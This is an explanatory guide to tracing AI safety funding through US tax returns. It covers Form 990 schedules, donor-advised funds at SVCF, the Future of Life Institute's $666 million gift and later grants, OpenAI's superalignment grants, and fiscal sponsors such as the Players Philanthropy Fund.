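Kindora seems to show the 50 largest grants, the smallest of which is $1.49 million. If so, no single payment to CSET, Horizon or Redwood was larger than that. A grant the size of the Alignment Research Center's would have been too small to appear. The groups' absence from the list is weak evidence that they lost funding, because they could have received several smaller payments, or grants that Coefficient Giving recommended from another source.

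Several British groups appear in the newer list but not in the earlier one. Good Ventures gave Meridian Impact $2.1 million for research fellowships on risks from advanced AI, Safe AI London $1.6 million in general support, and Arcadia Impact $1.6 million to support effective altruism and AI safety groups. It also gave the University of Oxford $1.7 million for a program on technical AI governance.

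Kindora's page omits much of the useful information in the original return, including contractors, donors and grants approved for future payment. It lists only 50 grants, a small part of the total. Grantable counted 493 grants in the return that seems to cover the year to June 2024.

### What the grant list leaves out

For many of the largest grants, the only purpose listed is "general support". Other entries are hardly clearer, such as $154,000 to Stanford for "research in computer science department", which could be AI safety research or something unrelated.

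The list also omits the reasons for a grant and how long it is meant to last. The $17.89 million for CSET could be one year's budget, an advance for several years or one payment from a larger grant. The second list helps when money is still due from a grant approved that year, and the statement on NC and PF recipients sometimes shows a series of payments. But most of the AI grants went to universities and public charities, which that statement does not cover.

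The grant list also has no column for cause area, so AI grants are listed alongside grants for malaria treatment and chicken welfare. The newer grants on Kindora include $2.3 million to Pattern Labs, a company that tests the security of AI models, for tools and analysis "focused on global security". Someone who did not know the company would have little reason to count this as an AI grant.

Funders' own pages often supply details missing from their returns. Good Ventures' *MATS Research* (2024) describes a $660,000 grant for research expenses during the winter 2024–25 training program. It gives the month of the award, explains what the program teaches and places the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The return for the year to June 2023 has no such labels, so anyone who wants an AI safety total from it has to sort its 464 lines by hand.

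## Reading a public charity's return

A public charity reports grants to US recipients on Schedule I of its Form 990, grants abroad on Schedule F, and large donors on Schedule B. Of these three schedules, only Schedule I gives the public the names of the organizations involved.

Part IX of the main form, which breaks down the year's expenses, is a good place to start. Its first three lines give total grants to US organizations, to individuals in the US and to recipients abroad. The public return names only the recipients behind the first total, so the other two add up to the amount that went to unnamed recipients. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, reported $13.37 million, $103,000 and $50,000 on these lines for 2021, according to Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute*. About 1% of its grant money therefore went to unnamed recipients. For a charity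 that mainly funds groups in Britain, the share could be close to 100%.

### US grants on Schedule I

The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024) require a charity to list every US organization or government body that received more than $5,000 from it during the year. The threshold applies to each recipient's total, so the charity must list a group that received three grants of $2,000 but need not list one that received only a single grant of $5,000.

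The table lists the columns, using as an example a grant to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, reported in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024.

| Column | What the charity enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Recipient's legal name and address | Center for AI Safety Inc, San Francisco |
| (b) | Recipient's EIN | 88-1751310 |
| (c) | Section of the tax code that makes it exempt | 501(c)(3) |
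| (d) | Cash grants for the year | $333,333 |
| (e) to (g) | Value of any noncash gift, how the charity valued it and what it was | $0 |
| (h) | Purpose | Research to ensure AI safety |

Searching by EIN finds a recipient even when the funder misspelled its name. The purpose column is less dependable. The IRS tells charities to avoid vague words such as "educational" and "scientific", but it gives "general support" as an example of a good description.

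A charity reports grants to individuals in a separate part of the schedule, without naming the recipients. It describes each type of aid and gives the total amount and the number of recipients, which can be an estimate. If it paid 12 independent researchers $40,000 each, the return might show only "stipends for AI safety research", 12 recipients and $480,000. Money sent to a university for one particular student also belongs in this part, so the return may name neither the student nor the university. A private foundation has to name each person, as Good Ventures did with its scholarships.

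Schedule I also leaves out payments to contractors who mainly serve the charity's own needs. Form 990 lists only the five highest-paid contractors that received more than $100,000, so a charity could pay a small research group $90,000 for a report without naming the group anywhere in the return.

### OpenAI's grants in 2024

OpenAI's return covers the nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, but not the company's own spending on safety research. The 22 lines in the grant list add up to $7,610,333, the same as the total in Part IX, so the list is not missing any small grants.

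| Purpose | Lines | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment research grants | 14 | $4,927,000 |
| AI Safety Fund, through Meridian Prime | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Research to ensure AI safety, at the Center for AI Safety | 1 | $333,333 |
| Economic opportunity, education, farming and other causes | 6 | $1,350,000 |

"Superalignment" was OpenAI's name for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The superalignment grants alone give a total of $4.9 million for AI safety, and adding the next two rows raises it to $6.3 million. The second figure seems better, although the $1 million for the AI Safety Fund went to a body that makes its own grants, and OpenAI's return does not show who eventually received that money.

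The largest superalignment grants, $950,000 each, went to Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. All the recipients were academic institutions except EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The return does not name a professor or laboratory at any of the academic institutions, so Stanford's $524,000 could have gone to one team or several.

The University of Michigan appears twice under the same EIN, with $102,000 and $170,000. Under the instructions, filers should report one total per recipient, so OpenAI should probably have reported $272,000 on one line. Its recipient count at the bottom of the schedule also includes Michigan twice. The 22 lines represent 21 recipients, and removing duplicate EINs before counting grantees avoids this error.

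OpenAI answered "no" to the form's questions about grants abroad and grants to individuals. If it supported foreign researchers or individual students in 2024, the money must have come from another part of the group, such as the company.

OpenAI signed this 2024 return on November 17, 2025, and a newer one is now out. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026), citing The New York Times, reported the $167 billion total on December 1, 2026, up from only $14.7 million in this return. The new figure includes the foundation's stake in the company, so the increase is weak evidence of how much it gave away. Readers can check its giving in the new return's grant list.

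### Grants that run over several years

The amount in column (d) can differ from what the charity paid that year. A charity that uses accrual accounting and follows the usual US standard for nonprofits reports the present value of a multiyear grant (what the future payments are worth today) when it commits to the grant. Its later returns show only the small increases in that value as the payments get closer.

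Suppose a charity promises an AI safety group $3 million at the end of 2024. It pays $1 million immediately and will pay the same amount at the end of 2025 and 2026. With a discount rate of 5%, its returns would show:

| Year | Paid | Reported on Schedule I |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1,000,000 | $2,859,000 |
| 2025 | $1,000,000 | $93,000 |
| 2026 | $1,000,000 | $48,000 |
| Total | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |

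The group received the same amount each year, but someone comparing the first two returns would think the funder had cut its support by 97%.

Conditions on a grant affect when a charity records it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) records an unconditional grant when it promises the money, usually when it notifies the recipient, according to its *Financial Statements* for 2025. It records a conditional grant only once the recipient has substantially met the conditions. If a charity pays the second half of a grant only after a successful first year, for example, the two halves can appear in different returns.

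Unlike a foundation's return, Form 990 has no separate list of promised grants, but Part XII gives the accounting method and the balance sheet in Part X shows grants payable. If grants payable is large, Schedule I may include money the charity has not yet paid. FLI owed only $43,000 at the end of 2025, after making $26.7 million in grants, so unpaid grants hardly affect that year's total.

OpenAI's $333,333 for the Center for AI Safety is a third of $1 million, so it could be one installment of a larger grant, or simply a one-time grant of an odd amount. OpenAI reported no grants payable at the end of 2024, so if the money was an installment, the later payments were probably conditional, or OpenAI does not use accrual accounting.

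These rules will probably stay the same next year. The IRS's draft *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2026), dated July 27, keeps the columns, the $5,000 threshold and the accrual rule for tax year 2026 onward. The only announced change is that charities will also use Schedule I to report certain contributions of more than $5,000 to "Trump accounts", a new type of savings account for children. Nothing in the draft would make AI safety grants easier or harder to find, though the IRS can still revise it.

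### Grants abroad on Schedule F

When a US public charity funds an AI safety group in London, the group's name does not appear in the return. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule F (Form 990)* (2023) tell charities to leave blank the first two columns, which are for the recipient's name and EIN. The charity still has to give each recipient of more than $5,000 its own line, with the region, purpose, amount and method of payment.

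The regions are large. "Europe" covers 42 countries and territories, including the UK, and "East Asia and the Pacific" includes both Australia and Singapore. "North America" is much more useful because it means only Canada and Mexico, so a grant there for AI alignment research most likely went to Canada. The region is normally that of the recipient's main foreign office, so a London group working in India would appear under Europe.

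If a public charity had made Good Ventures' $260,499 grant to the Technion, its return would have shown the amount, the purpose (interpretability research) and the region (Middle East and North Africa), but not the Technion's name.

Sending the money through a US organization does not necessarily make it more visible. If a charity gives a US group $200,000 to pass on to a particular institute in Oxford, the charity must report the grant on Schedule F, where neither the US group nor the institute would appear by name.

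Charities do not seem to apply this rule consistently. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* includes a grant of $292,264 to CAF America, a US charity that passes donations to organizations abroad. The purpose column lists three projects: Teesside University in England, the UQAM Foundation in Canada and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. FLI appears to have reported this grant on Schedule I, perhaps because CAF America had the final say over the money. Searching the purpose column for foreign groups is therefore worthwhile, even though they should rarely appear there.

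When the IRS redesigned Form 990 for tax year 2008, its draft of Schedule F would have made public each country where a charity worked and the names of the foreign organizations it funded. Charities objected that this could endanger staff, volunteers and partners in unsafe places. Many wanted the IRS to collect the information but keep some or all of it from the public. The IRS's *Schedule F, Statement of Activities Outside the United States* (2007) explains that the agency can withhold information from a Form 990 only where a statute allows it, and none allowed it here. The IRS decided to ask for regions instead of countries and to leave out organizations' names, and said it expected to keep doing so until it had the power to redact such details.

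The safety argument for leaving out names is strong for a medical charity in a war zone and weak for an AI institute in Oxford, but the form omits the names of both. The IRS does not receive the names in these returns either, so there is no unredacted version for a researcher to request.

### Working out who received a foreign grant

The best clue is an unusual amount, which a reader can search for in the funder's announcements and the recipient's accounts, along with words from the purpose. Grants made in pounds or euros often look odd in dollars, so it can help to convert them back. For example, a grant of $190,500 would be exactly £150,000 at an exchange rate of $1.27 to the pound.

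Schedule F also gives the number of listed recipients that are charities or the equivalent and the number that are not. If a return lists only one foreign grant and puts its recipient in the second group, the recipient is unlikely to be a registered charity.

FLI's 2021 return is a good test because it reported sending only $50,000 abroad. *Future of Life Institute*, a wiki page on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, lists Joe Farman, Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen among the winners of FLI's annual prize, the Future of Life Award. They appear to be the winners for 2021. Farman was British, and the other two are American. If each prize was $50,000, Farman's would account for all the money abroad, and the other two for $100,000 of the $103,000 that went to individuals in the US.

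The match is plausible, but $50,000 is a very common grant size. FLI could have paid the prizes in a different year or given the $50,000 to a foreign organization. The match is a guess until FLI or a recipient confirms it.

### Why donors' names are missing

Section 6104 of the tax code makes charity returns public, except for donors' names and addresses. The exception does not cover donors to private foundations and certain political groups. Where it applies, the IRS can withhold donors' names, but Congress has not given it the same power over the names of grant recipients abroad.

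The main argument for keeping donors' names secret is that donors to unpopular causes may face harassment, which could discourage them from giving. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), when it struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state their lists of large donors. The argument for naming a foundation's donors is that they often control the foundation, so the public has more reason to check whether they benefit from it.

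The rule applies however large the amount or strong the public interest. Donald Trump's presidential library foundation raised $57.6 million in 2025, and its return does not identify the donors, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's Presidential Library Raised $57.6M in Seven Months* (2026).

The amounts on Schedule B are still useful because a reader can look for the same figures in possible funders' grant lists. But the schedule generally covers only donors who gave at least $5,000 during the year, and many charities with broad public support can use a threshold of 2% of their total contributions if that is higher. Such a charity could leave out a $900,000 gift if it raised $50 million. OpenAI's nonprofit did not have to file Schedule B for 2024 because its contributions that year totaled only $4,433.

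### The Future of Life Institute's $666 million gift

FLI's returns show how much a reader can learn about a very large gift without the donor's name. Its EIN is 47-1052538, and ProPublica's page *Future Of Life Institute* has its returns from 2014 to 2024. The table gives figures from the recent returns, and figures for 2025 from FLI's audited accounts.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year-end |
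|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

In 2021, FLI's contributions were nearly 1,400 times those of the year before. Its return lists $665,882,523 in noncash gifts, which explains the jump. FLI also reported a $123.6 million loss on asset sales that year, which suggests that the donated assets had a volatile price.

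The donor's name came from outside the return. The Politico article *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) reported that the money came from a single cryptocurrency tycoon. The donor was Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page confirms that Buterin made "a major unconditional contribution" in 2021 and calls him its largest donor "by far". The page does not give the amount, but FLI's returns show no other year in which it received enough to include a gift of that size.

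Politico called the money "previously unreported" in March 2024. FLI's return for 2021 was due by November 15, 2022 at the latest, so anyone could probably have learned the amount more than a year earlier by asking FLI for a copy.

#### Where the money went next

The Future of Life Institute's net assets fell by $525 million in 2022. Its *Statements of Financial Position* for that year show $372.7 million in grants to charities and $150.8 million in investment losses. Without the grant list, those grants would look like one of the largest donations to AI safety in history.

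Much of the money went to organizations with ties to FLI. Kindora lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to establish and fund the Future of Life Foundation, each described in the purpose column as "a related organization to FLI". FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, sits on the boards of both foundations. The Lightcone Foundation, in Sparks, Nevada, is easy to confuse with Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley organization that runs the online forum LessWrong.

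Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but they must be from 2022. According to Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation*, the foundation reported contributions of exactly $25,025,000 for 2022, the same amount FLI gave it. The Lightcone grant is too large for any other year, since FLI's total expenses did not exceed $50 million in 2021, 2023, 2024 or 2025.

Kindora also seems to have combined three years of returns into one figure. It puts FLI's annual giving at $207.1 million, the sum of the 21 grants it labels 2025. Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* counts 21 grants over three years: five in 2022, four in 2023 and 12 in 2024.

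The two grants to related organizations make up half of the $372.7 million for 2022. Kindora lists nine grants from 2022 and 2023. Even if all nine were from 2022, they would total only $200.8 million, leaving at least $171.9 million unexplained. Some of that could be grants abroad or noncash grants, which Schedule I puts in a separate column that a data site might not copy. Future of Life Institute's *2022 Grants* also highlights awards to the Foresight Institute and an AI policy program at Berkeley that are not among the nine. A reader who needs the full breakdown can check both columns of Schedule I in the return itself, then Schedule F.

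Some of the money has since come back to FLI. In 2025, FLI received $45,197,838 from the Lightcone Foundation and only about $37,000 from all other donors. FLI's *Finances* page describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment, and the Lightcone Foundation probably now holds much of it. Adding FLI's 2022 grants to its 2025 spending would therefore count some of the same money twice. A reader can avoid this by counting money only when it reaches someone outside the group of related organizations.

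FLI's 2025 return should show the Lightcone money as a large contribution with the donor's name withheld. The audited accounts, which FLI posted in the German parliament's lobby register, name the Lightcone Foundation. The auditors signed them on June 16, 2026, five months before the return's final deadline. A charity that lobbies abroad can therefore disclose more in a foreign register, and sooner, than in its US return.

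The accounts classify FLI under section 509(a)(3), which covers organizations that support other public charities and does not require broad public support. FLI can therefore depend on one donor for 99% of its revenue and still be a public charity. If FLI had been a private foundation in 2021, its public return would have had to name Buterin.

FLI and its related organizations also share costs, so grants alone do not show all the money moving between them. Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* show that the related organizations owed FLI $1.1 million at the end of 2025 for payroll and other expenses it had paid for them, up from $551,333 a year earlier.

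FLI's grant list also explains its odd donation of $161,864 to Good Ventures. The list includes a grant of $161,865, a dollar more, for an AI fellowship program "supporting promising machine learning researchers".

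## Grants from donor-advised funds

Public charities' public tax returns omit donors' names, including the returns of organizations that sponsor donor-advised funds (DAFs). When a donor recommends a grant to an AI safety group through a DAF, the sponsoring organization's return lists the group but not the donor.

### One gift, step by step

Suppose an engineer at an AI company paid $10,000 for shares that are now worth $1 million. In December 2024 she gives them to a sponsoring organization, which sells them and credits the money to an account in a name she picks. In 2027 she recommends a $400,000 grant to an AI safety group. The sponsoring organization checks that the group is a charity and sends the money.

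| Date | What happens | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | She gives the shares and takes a tax deduction | The gift, as part of the organization's total contributions |
| 2025 and 2026 | The money stays invested | The balance, as part of the total for all accounts |
| Early 2027 | She recommends a grant | Nothing |
| Spring 2027 | The organization pays the group | A line naming the group, in the return for 2027 |

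If the sponsoring organization uses the calendar year and takes the full extension, it files that last return in November 2028, almost four years after the gift. The group's return for 2027 includes the $400,000 in contributions, but the public copy does not even name the sponsoring organization.

The engineer gets her deduction for 2024, subject to limits based on her income, although no AI safety group receives anything until 2027. She also avoids capital gains tax on the shares. Federal law sets no deadline for the account to pay out, whereas a private foundation must distribute about 5% of its investments each year.

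Her reason may be taxes rather than privacy. If the company is not publicly traded and she has held the shares for more than a year, she can generally deduct their full $1 million value if she gives them to a public charity, but only the $10,000 she paid if she gives them to her own private foundation.

The year of a grant from a donor-advised fund is a poor guide to when the donor gave the money, because the money can stay in the fund for years. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF), one of the sponsoring organizations that Coefficient Giving uses, received $3.17 billion in contributions in 2013 and 2014 and had $1.26 billion in expenses, according to ProPublica's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation*. In 2023, it received $1.24 billion in contributions and had $5.16 billion in expenses.

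### What Schedule D adds

Sponsoring organizations report on their advised funds in Part I of Schedule D, a supplement to Form 990. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule D (Form 990)* (2024) ask for four totals, each covering all the accounts together:

- the number of accounts at the end of the year
- the contributions they received during the year
- the grants they made during the year
- their value at the end of the year

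With only these totals, a reader cannot tell active accounts from idle ones. If one account received $10 million and made no grants, while another received nothing and granted $10 million, the schedule would show $10 million in and $10 million out.

The grant total can also be larger than the amount that left the organization, because the IRS tells filers to include transfers between accounts within the organization. If one donor moves $5 million to another donor's account at the same organization, and the second donor then sends it to a university, the grants line shows $10 million.

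A second column covers similar accounts that do not legally count as advised funds, such as a fund that pays only a single named organization. A fund that a donor set up solely for one AI research institute might therefore appear there, again only as part of a total.

Schedule B doesn't help either. If SVCF used a threshold of 2% of its 2023 contributions, it could have left out gifts below about $24.9 million. The engineer's $1 million would then not have appeared there, even as an amount without a name.

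### SVCF's grants to the Center for AI Safety

Recipients appear in Schedule I. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a page compiled from tax data, lists five grants to the Center from sponsoring organizations in 2023 and 2024.

| Sponsoring organization | Year | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVCF | 2023 | Sciences | $1,455,200 |
| SVCF | 2024 | Sciences | $1,050,540 |
| Vanguard Charitable | 2024 | For recipient's exempt purpose | $216,000 |
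| Daffy Charitable Fund | 2023 | General support of mission | $50,000 |
| Daffy Charitable Fund | 2024 | General support of mission | $50,000 |

The two SVCF grants total $2,505,740. None of the five purposes mentions AI, so a keyword search of the purpose column would miss all of this money.

Grantable's figures are a copy. Readers can confirm them in SVCF's own return (EIN 20-5205488) by finding the Schedule I lines with the Center's EIN, 88-1751310. SVCF uses the calendar year, so the year labels should not cause confusion. One reason to trust the copy is that the $333,333 grant from OpenAI that Grantable lists matches OpenAI's return exactly.

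The Center's entry is easy to overlook in a return this size. SVCF made 3,576 grants totaling $3.2 billion in 2024, according to Grantable's grantmaking profile, *Silicon Valley Community Foundation*. The Center received about $1 of every $3,000 granted.

The profile says SVCF's own priorities are issues such as housing and early childhood in the Silicon Valley region. A grant to an AI safety group in San Francisco has little to do with these, so it most likely came from a donor-advised fund. But the return does not show whose fund it was, or whether there was more than one. Schedule I lists one total per recipient, so the $1,455,200 could have come from one donor or several.

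### Testing a possible donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is an obvious candidate. It describes itself on its website as a "virtual fund" that helps donors decide where to give, and it keeps an advised fund at SVCF under its own name. It also publishes its recommended grants, including several to the Center in 2023 and 2024.

| Round | Amount for the Center |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $22,000 |
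| Second half of 2023 | $909,000 |
| 2024 main round | $1,146,000 |
| 2024 Initiative Committee | $1,000,000 |
| 2024 Initiative Committee | $300,000 |
| 2024 hardware round | $22,000 from two funders |

No combination of the amounts in the table adds up to either SVCF total, because every amount is a whole number of thousands and SVCF's totals end in $200 and $540. Either both totals include other donors' money, or the fund paid amounts different from those it published.

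Some of the grants can also be ruled out individually. The $1,146,000 grant is larger than the entire SVCF line for 2024. The two Initiative Committee grants probably never passed through SVCF, because the fund processes such grants through a separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp.

That leaves the 2023 rounds as possible parts of the 2023 line. Subtracting them gives amounts to look for in other funders' databases:

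| If SVCF's 2023 line includes | Amount left to explain |
|---|---|
| The $22,000 grant | $1,433,200 |
| The $909,000 grant | $546,200 |
| Both | $524,200 |

A published grant to the Center for almost exactly one of these amounts would be a good clue, especially if the funder is known to have an account at SVCF. The match would still need confirming, because the fund's list gives Jaan Tallinn as the source of both 2023 grants, and he may have paid them without using SVCF.

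### Other clues to the donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists "SFF DAF" as the source of 32 of its early grants, made in 2019 and 2020 and worth about $2.9 million in total. These are among the few AI safety grants that a funder has publicly identified as coming from a donor-advised fund.

Matching the fund's recommendations to the tax return still takes some work. In the third quarter of 2019, the fund recommended $110,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality and $260,000 for LessWrong, which the center received on LessWrong's behalf. If SVCF paid both that year, its return should show at least $370,000 for the center and nothing under LessWrong's name. That total would also include any other SVCF donor's gift to the center.

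Later entries usually name a person instead of an account. For 2026 the list credits many grants to both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, including $3,011,000 that appears to be Moskovitz's share of a grant to Lightcone Infrastructure. The entry names the donor, but the payer could be Moskovitz himself, Good Ventures or a sponsoring organization. A reader looking for the payment in a tax return may have to check all of them.

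Recipients sometimes name the donor missing from the filing. A research group may list its donors on its website, and researchers often thank funders in their papers. An acknowledgement is good evidence that the donor supported the work, but it rarely gives an amount or a payer, and the donor may also have given directly. The evidence is strongest when the amount and year also match the grant in the filing.

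The return of whoever put money into the account is another place to look. Grantable's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation*, a separate page on grants SVCF has received, shows that the Sobrato Family Foundation gave $5 million in 2024 for "the Resonance Philanthropies DAF #4176". The purpose column identifies the account, but SVCF's Schedule I would not show which grants the account later made.

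In 2024, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF) $2,470,096 and named the projects the money was for, including Encode, the Tarbell journalism center and the Collective Intelligence Project, all of which work on AI. Checking SVCF grants to these groups against FLI's return before adding them to a total can help avoid counting the same money twice.

The Lightcone Foundation also gave SVCF $10 million in 2022. The foundation appears to be the one that FLI set up that year after Vitalik Buterin's gift. If so, some of Buterin's money may have reached other groups as SVCF grants, with no public link to him.

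Occasionally the sponsoring organization's return contains a hint about its donors. ProPublica's copy of SVCF's list of highly paid staff for 2017 includes a "Managing Director of Hasting Fund", apparently a misspelling of the Hastings Fund, which Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings set up. Few accounts are large enough to need a director, so this will seldom help with AI safety grants.

A recipient's close ties to one donor can also help identify who was behind a grant. SVCF does not comment on individual donors, but Associated Press' *Where tech, politics & giving meet* (2024) reported that SVCF's grants reveal some of them, including Mark Zuckerberg and people who made their money in AI. This works best for a project that one donor founded. The Center for AI Safety has many supporters, so a grant to it does little to identify the donor.

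Money can also move from one sponsoring organization to another. The National Philanthropic Trust gave SVCF $925.6 million between 2022 and 2024, including $366.4 million in 2024 for "public, societal benefit". The Trust also holds advised funds, so part of this money probably came from donors moving their accounts. Adding up both organizations' grants would count that money twice. Someone tracing a gift backward would reach the Trust but still not know the donor.

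### Open Philanthropy's account at SVCF

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, very probably paid AI safety grants through SVCF in the late 2010s. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people and organizations, reproduces Open Philanthropy's description of its grantmaking in *Open Philanthropy Project and Silicon Valley Community Foundation have/had a hierarchical relationship*. According to that description, Open Philanthropy typically recommended grants to its advised fund at SVCF. The money came mainly from Cari Tuna and Moskovitz. AI safety was already one of Open Philanthropy's causes, so it would be surprising if none of its AI safety grants went through the fund.

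To identify a particular grant from a donor-advised fund, a reader could take a 2018 AI safety grant from Open Philanthropy's database and look for it in Good Ventures' tax returns. If it is not there, the reader could look for the same recipient and amount in the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's returns. A match there would be nearly conclusive if the amount was unusual or the recipient had few other donors.

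The LittleSis description is more than six years old, and the mix of payers has changed since. Good Ventures itself paid many of the large AI grants in the year to June 2023. It also gave the Center for AI Safety $5,160,000 and $4,025,729, according to Grantable. Those grants do not rule out further support through SVCF, because Coefficient Giving can recommend one grant to Good Ventures and another to a sponsoring organization.

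Form 990-PF can help trace money going into donor-advised funds. In Part VI-A, a private foundation must report whether it gave to a donor-advised fund over which it or a "disqualified person" had advisory privileges. Disqualified persons include the foundation's managers, its large donors and their close relatives. A foundation that answers "yes" must attach a statement about the gift.

The question matters because a gift to an advised fund can count toward a foundation's minimum 5% payout. Without the question, a foundation could meet that minimum by moving money to an account its founders advise, and the public would see only the sponsoring organization's name. The question shows readers that the grant list is incomplete, although it does not require the foundation to disclose where the money goes next.

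Good Ventures Foundation answered "no" for the year to June 2023, but a "no" covers only accounts that the foundation or its insiders advise. A foundation could truthfully answer "no" after funding an account advised by an unrelated person, so it is worth checking the grant list for sponsoring organizations too.

### Shares from AI company staff

Employees of AI companies could soon send far more money through donor-advised funds. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that other employees have committed shares that could be worth billions. Anthropic said it would match the employees' contributions.

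Forbes put each co-founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion based on a company valuation of $183 billion, which would make the seven pledges worth about $21 billion. But Anthropic's own 5% gift in November was valued at $74 billion, which implies a company worth nearly $1.5 trillion. Unless the co-founders' stakes have shrunk a great deal, their pledges are now worth well over $100 billion.

An employee who has made a pledge could fulfill it by giving shares to an advised fund, a private foundation or an operating charity, or by selling the shares and giving cash. Shares in a private company qualify for a larger deduction when given to an advised fund than to a private foundation, which was a good reason to use a fund. This matters less once the shares trade publicly, because gifts of publicly traded stock to a private foundation can usually be deducted at full value too. Privacy, low cost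 and the freedom to choose recipients later are still good reasons to use an advised fund.

It also matters whether a donor has only promised shares or has already given them. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes possible recipients, including Coefficient Giving, as still very aware of the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which ended a large source of AI safety funding. Shares already in an advised fund belong to the sponsoring organization, so the donor cannot take them back, but they can still lose value if the organization keeps them.

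Tax returns will give only rough signs of these gifts. Schedule M of Form 990 reports noncash gifts by type, with separate lines for publicly traded and closely held shares, but it does not name the companies. A sudden jump in gifts of shares to a sponsoring organization popular with Anthropic staff would suggest that staff were donating shares. However, some of the jump could come from employees of other companies, and the return would not show how much of the money was meant for AI safety.

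The grants themselves may be easier to spot. If many Anthropic employees support the same AI safety groups, those groups should start to appear in the Schedule I lists of several sponsoring organizations, with larger totals than before. A reader could measure that growth but couldn't tell how much of it came from Anthropic employees.

### Proposed rules

The Treasury and the IRS proposed new regulations on donor-advised funds in November 2023 and held a hearing in May 2024. The regulations would define more precisely which accounts count as donor-advised funds and which payments trigger a tax. One disputed provision would treat some donors' personal investment advisers as donor-advisors, which could restrict how the fund pays them. The regulations were still not final in mid-2025, and readers can check the Federal Register for their current status.

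The proposals mainly concern misuse of the accounts, such as payments that benefit the donor. None of them would show the public which account made a grant.

Section 4966 of the tax code taxes a sponsoring organization 20% of any grant it makes from a donor-advised fund to an individual. A donor who wants to support an independent alignment researcher therefore usually needs a charity to receive the money on the researcher's behalf, and the sponsoring organization's return names that charity instead of the researcher.

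Senators Angus King and Chuck Grassley introduced the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act in 2021, but it did not pass. It would have tied the tax benefits of many donor-advised funds to how soon they paid out, and limited foundations' ability to meet their payout requirement by giving to such funds. A law like that might shorten the wait between a gift to a fund and the fund's grant, but donors could still remain anonymous.

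### Privacy and disclosure

Anonymity protects donors from harassment and from frequent requests for money. It matters especially to staff of AI companies. An employee who thinks the industry is moving too fast may want to fund a group that campaigns against her employer, but she may not do so if her manager can look up the donation. Anonymity can also keep people from assuming that a recipient agrees with everything a famous donor believes.

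Supporters of disclosure point out that taxpayers subsidize gifts to donor-advised funds through the deduction, often years before a working charity benefits. Publishing each account's yearly contributions and grants, without the donor's name, would answer much of that complaint by showing which accounts were idle. It would reveal little about most donors, although people might be able to identify the owners of the largest accounts.

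Anonymous totals would not reveal conflicts of interest, which are a more serious problem in AI safety. Suppose employees of one company provided a third of the budget of a group that tests that company's models. Readers of the group's reports would have good reason to want to know this, but it would not appear in the group's return or the sponsoring organization's. The group itself might not know if the donors gave anonymously.

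The group could ask sponsoring organizations whether a large gift comes from staff of a company it evaluates, and decline the money if they will not answer. It could then publish the share of its budget that comes from each company's employees without naming them. Naming every donor would be heavy-handed, since most gifts create no conflict of interest.

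## Grants that pass through fiscal sponsors and regrantors

The recipient named in a tax return is often not the group that did the work. Many AI safety projects start without charitable status, so funders pay a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages the money on the project's behalf. Other grants go to a regrantor, an organization that divides the money into smaller grants of its own choosing. A funder usually knows which project it is supporting through a fiscal sponsor, but may not know who will receive the money it gives to a regrantor.

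### Fiscal sponsors

In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation paid for at least six AI projects through another charity.

| Recipient in the return | Purpose | Group behind the work | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Epoch's work on AI-related topics | Epoch | $1,960,000 |
| Effective Ventures Foundation USA | Longview Philanthropy's collaborative AI policy work | Longview | $769,680 |
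| Center for Applied Rationality | Lightcone project and team | Lightcone | $500,000 |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | Work related to misalignment in language models | Not named | $463,693 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism USA | Office for Harvard AI Safety Team | Harvard AI Safety Team | $250,000 |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | Development of database on AI incidents | Not named | $100,000 |

The purpose column names the group in four of the six lines. A search of the recipient names alone would find no money for Epoch or Lightcone.

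When the stated purpose describes the work but doesn't name the group, the amount can help identify it. Open Philanthropy has a page on a $463,693 grant to the Fund for Alignment Research, for projects on misalignment in language models led by the researcher Ethan Perez. Because the amount is so unusual and the purpose is the same, this is almost certainly the grant on the Players Philanthropy Fund line. Good Ventures' return also lists $49,500 for FAR AI Inc, which appears to be the same group after it became a charity.

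The Players Philanthropy Fund, based in Maryland, sponsors many unrelated projects. Good Ventures paid it $1,476,463 in seven lines, but only $563,693 was for AI. The largest line, $788,000, was for starting new animal advocacy charities. Anyone who labeled the Fund an AI safety group and counted every payment to it would overstate the AI total by more than $900,000.

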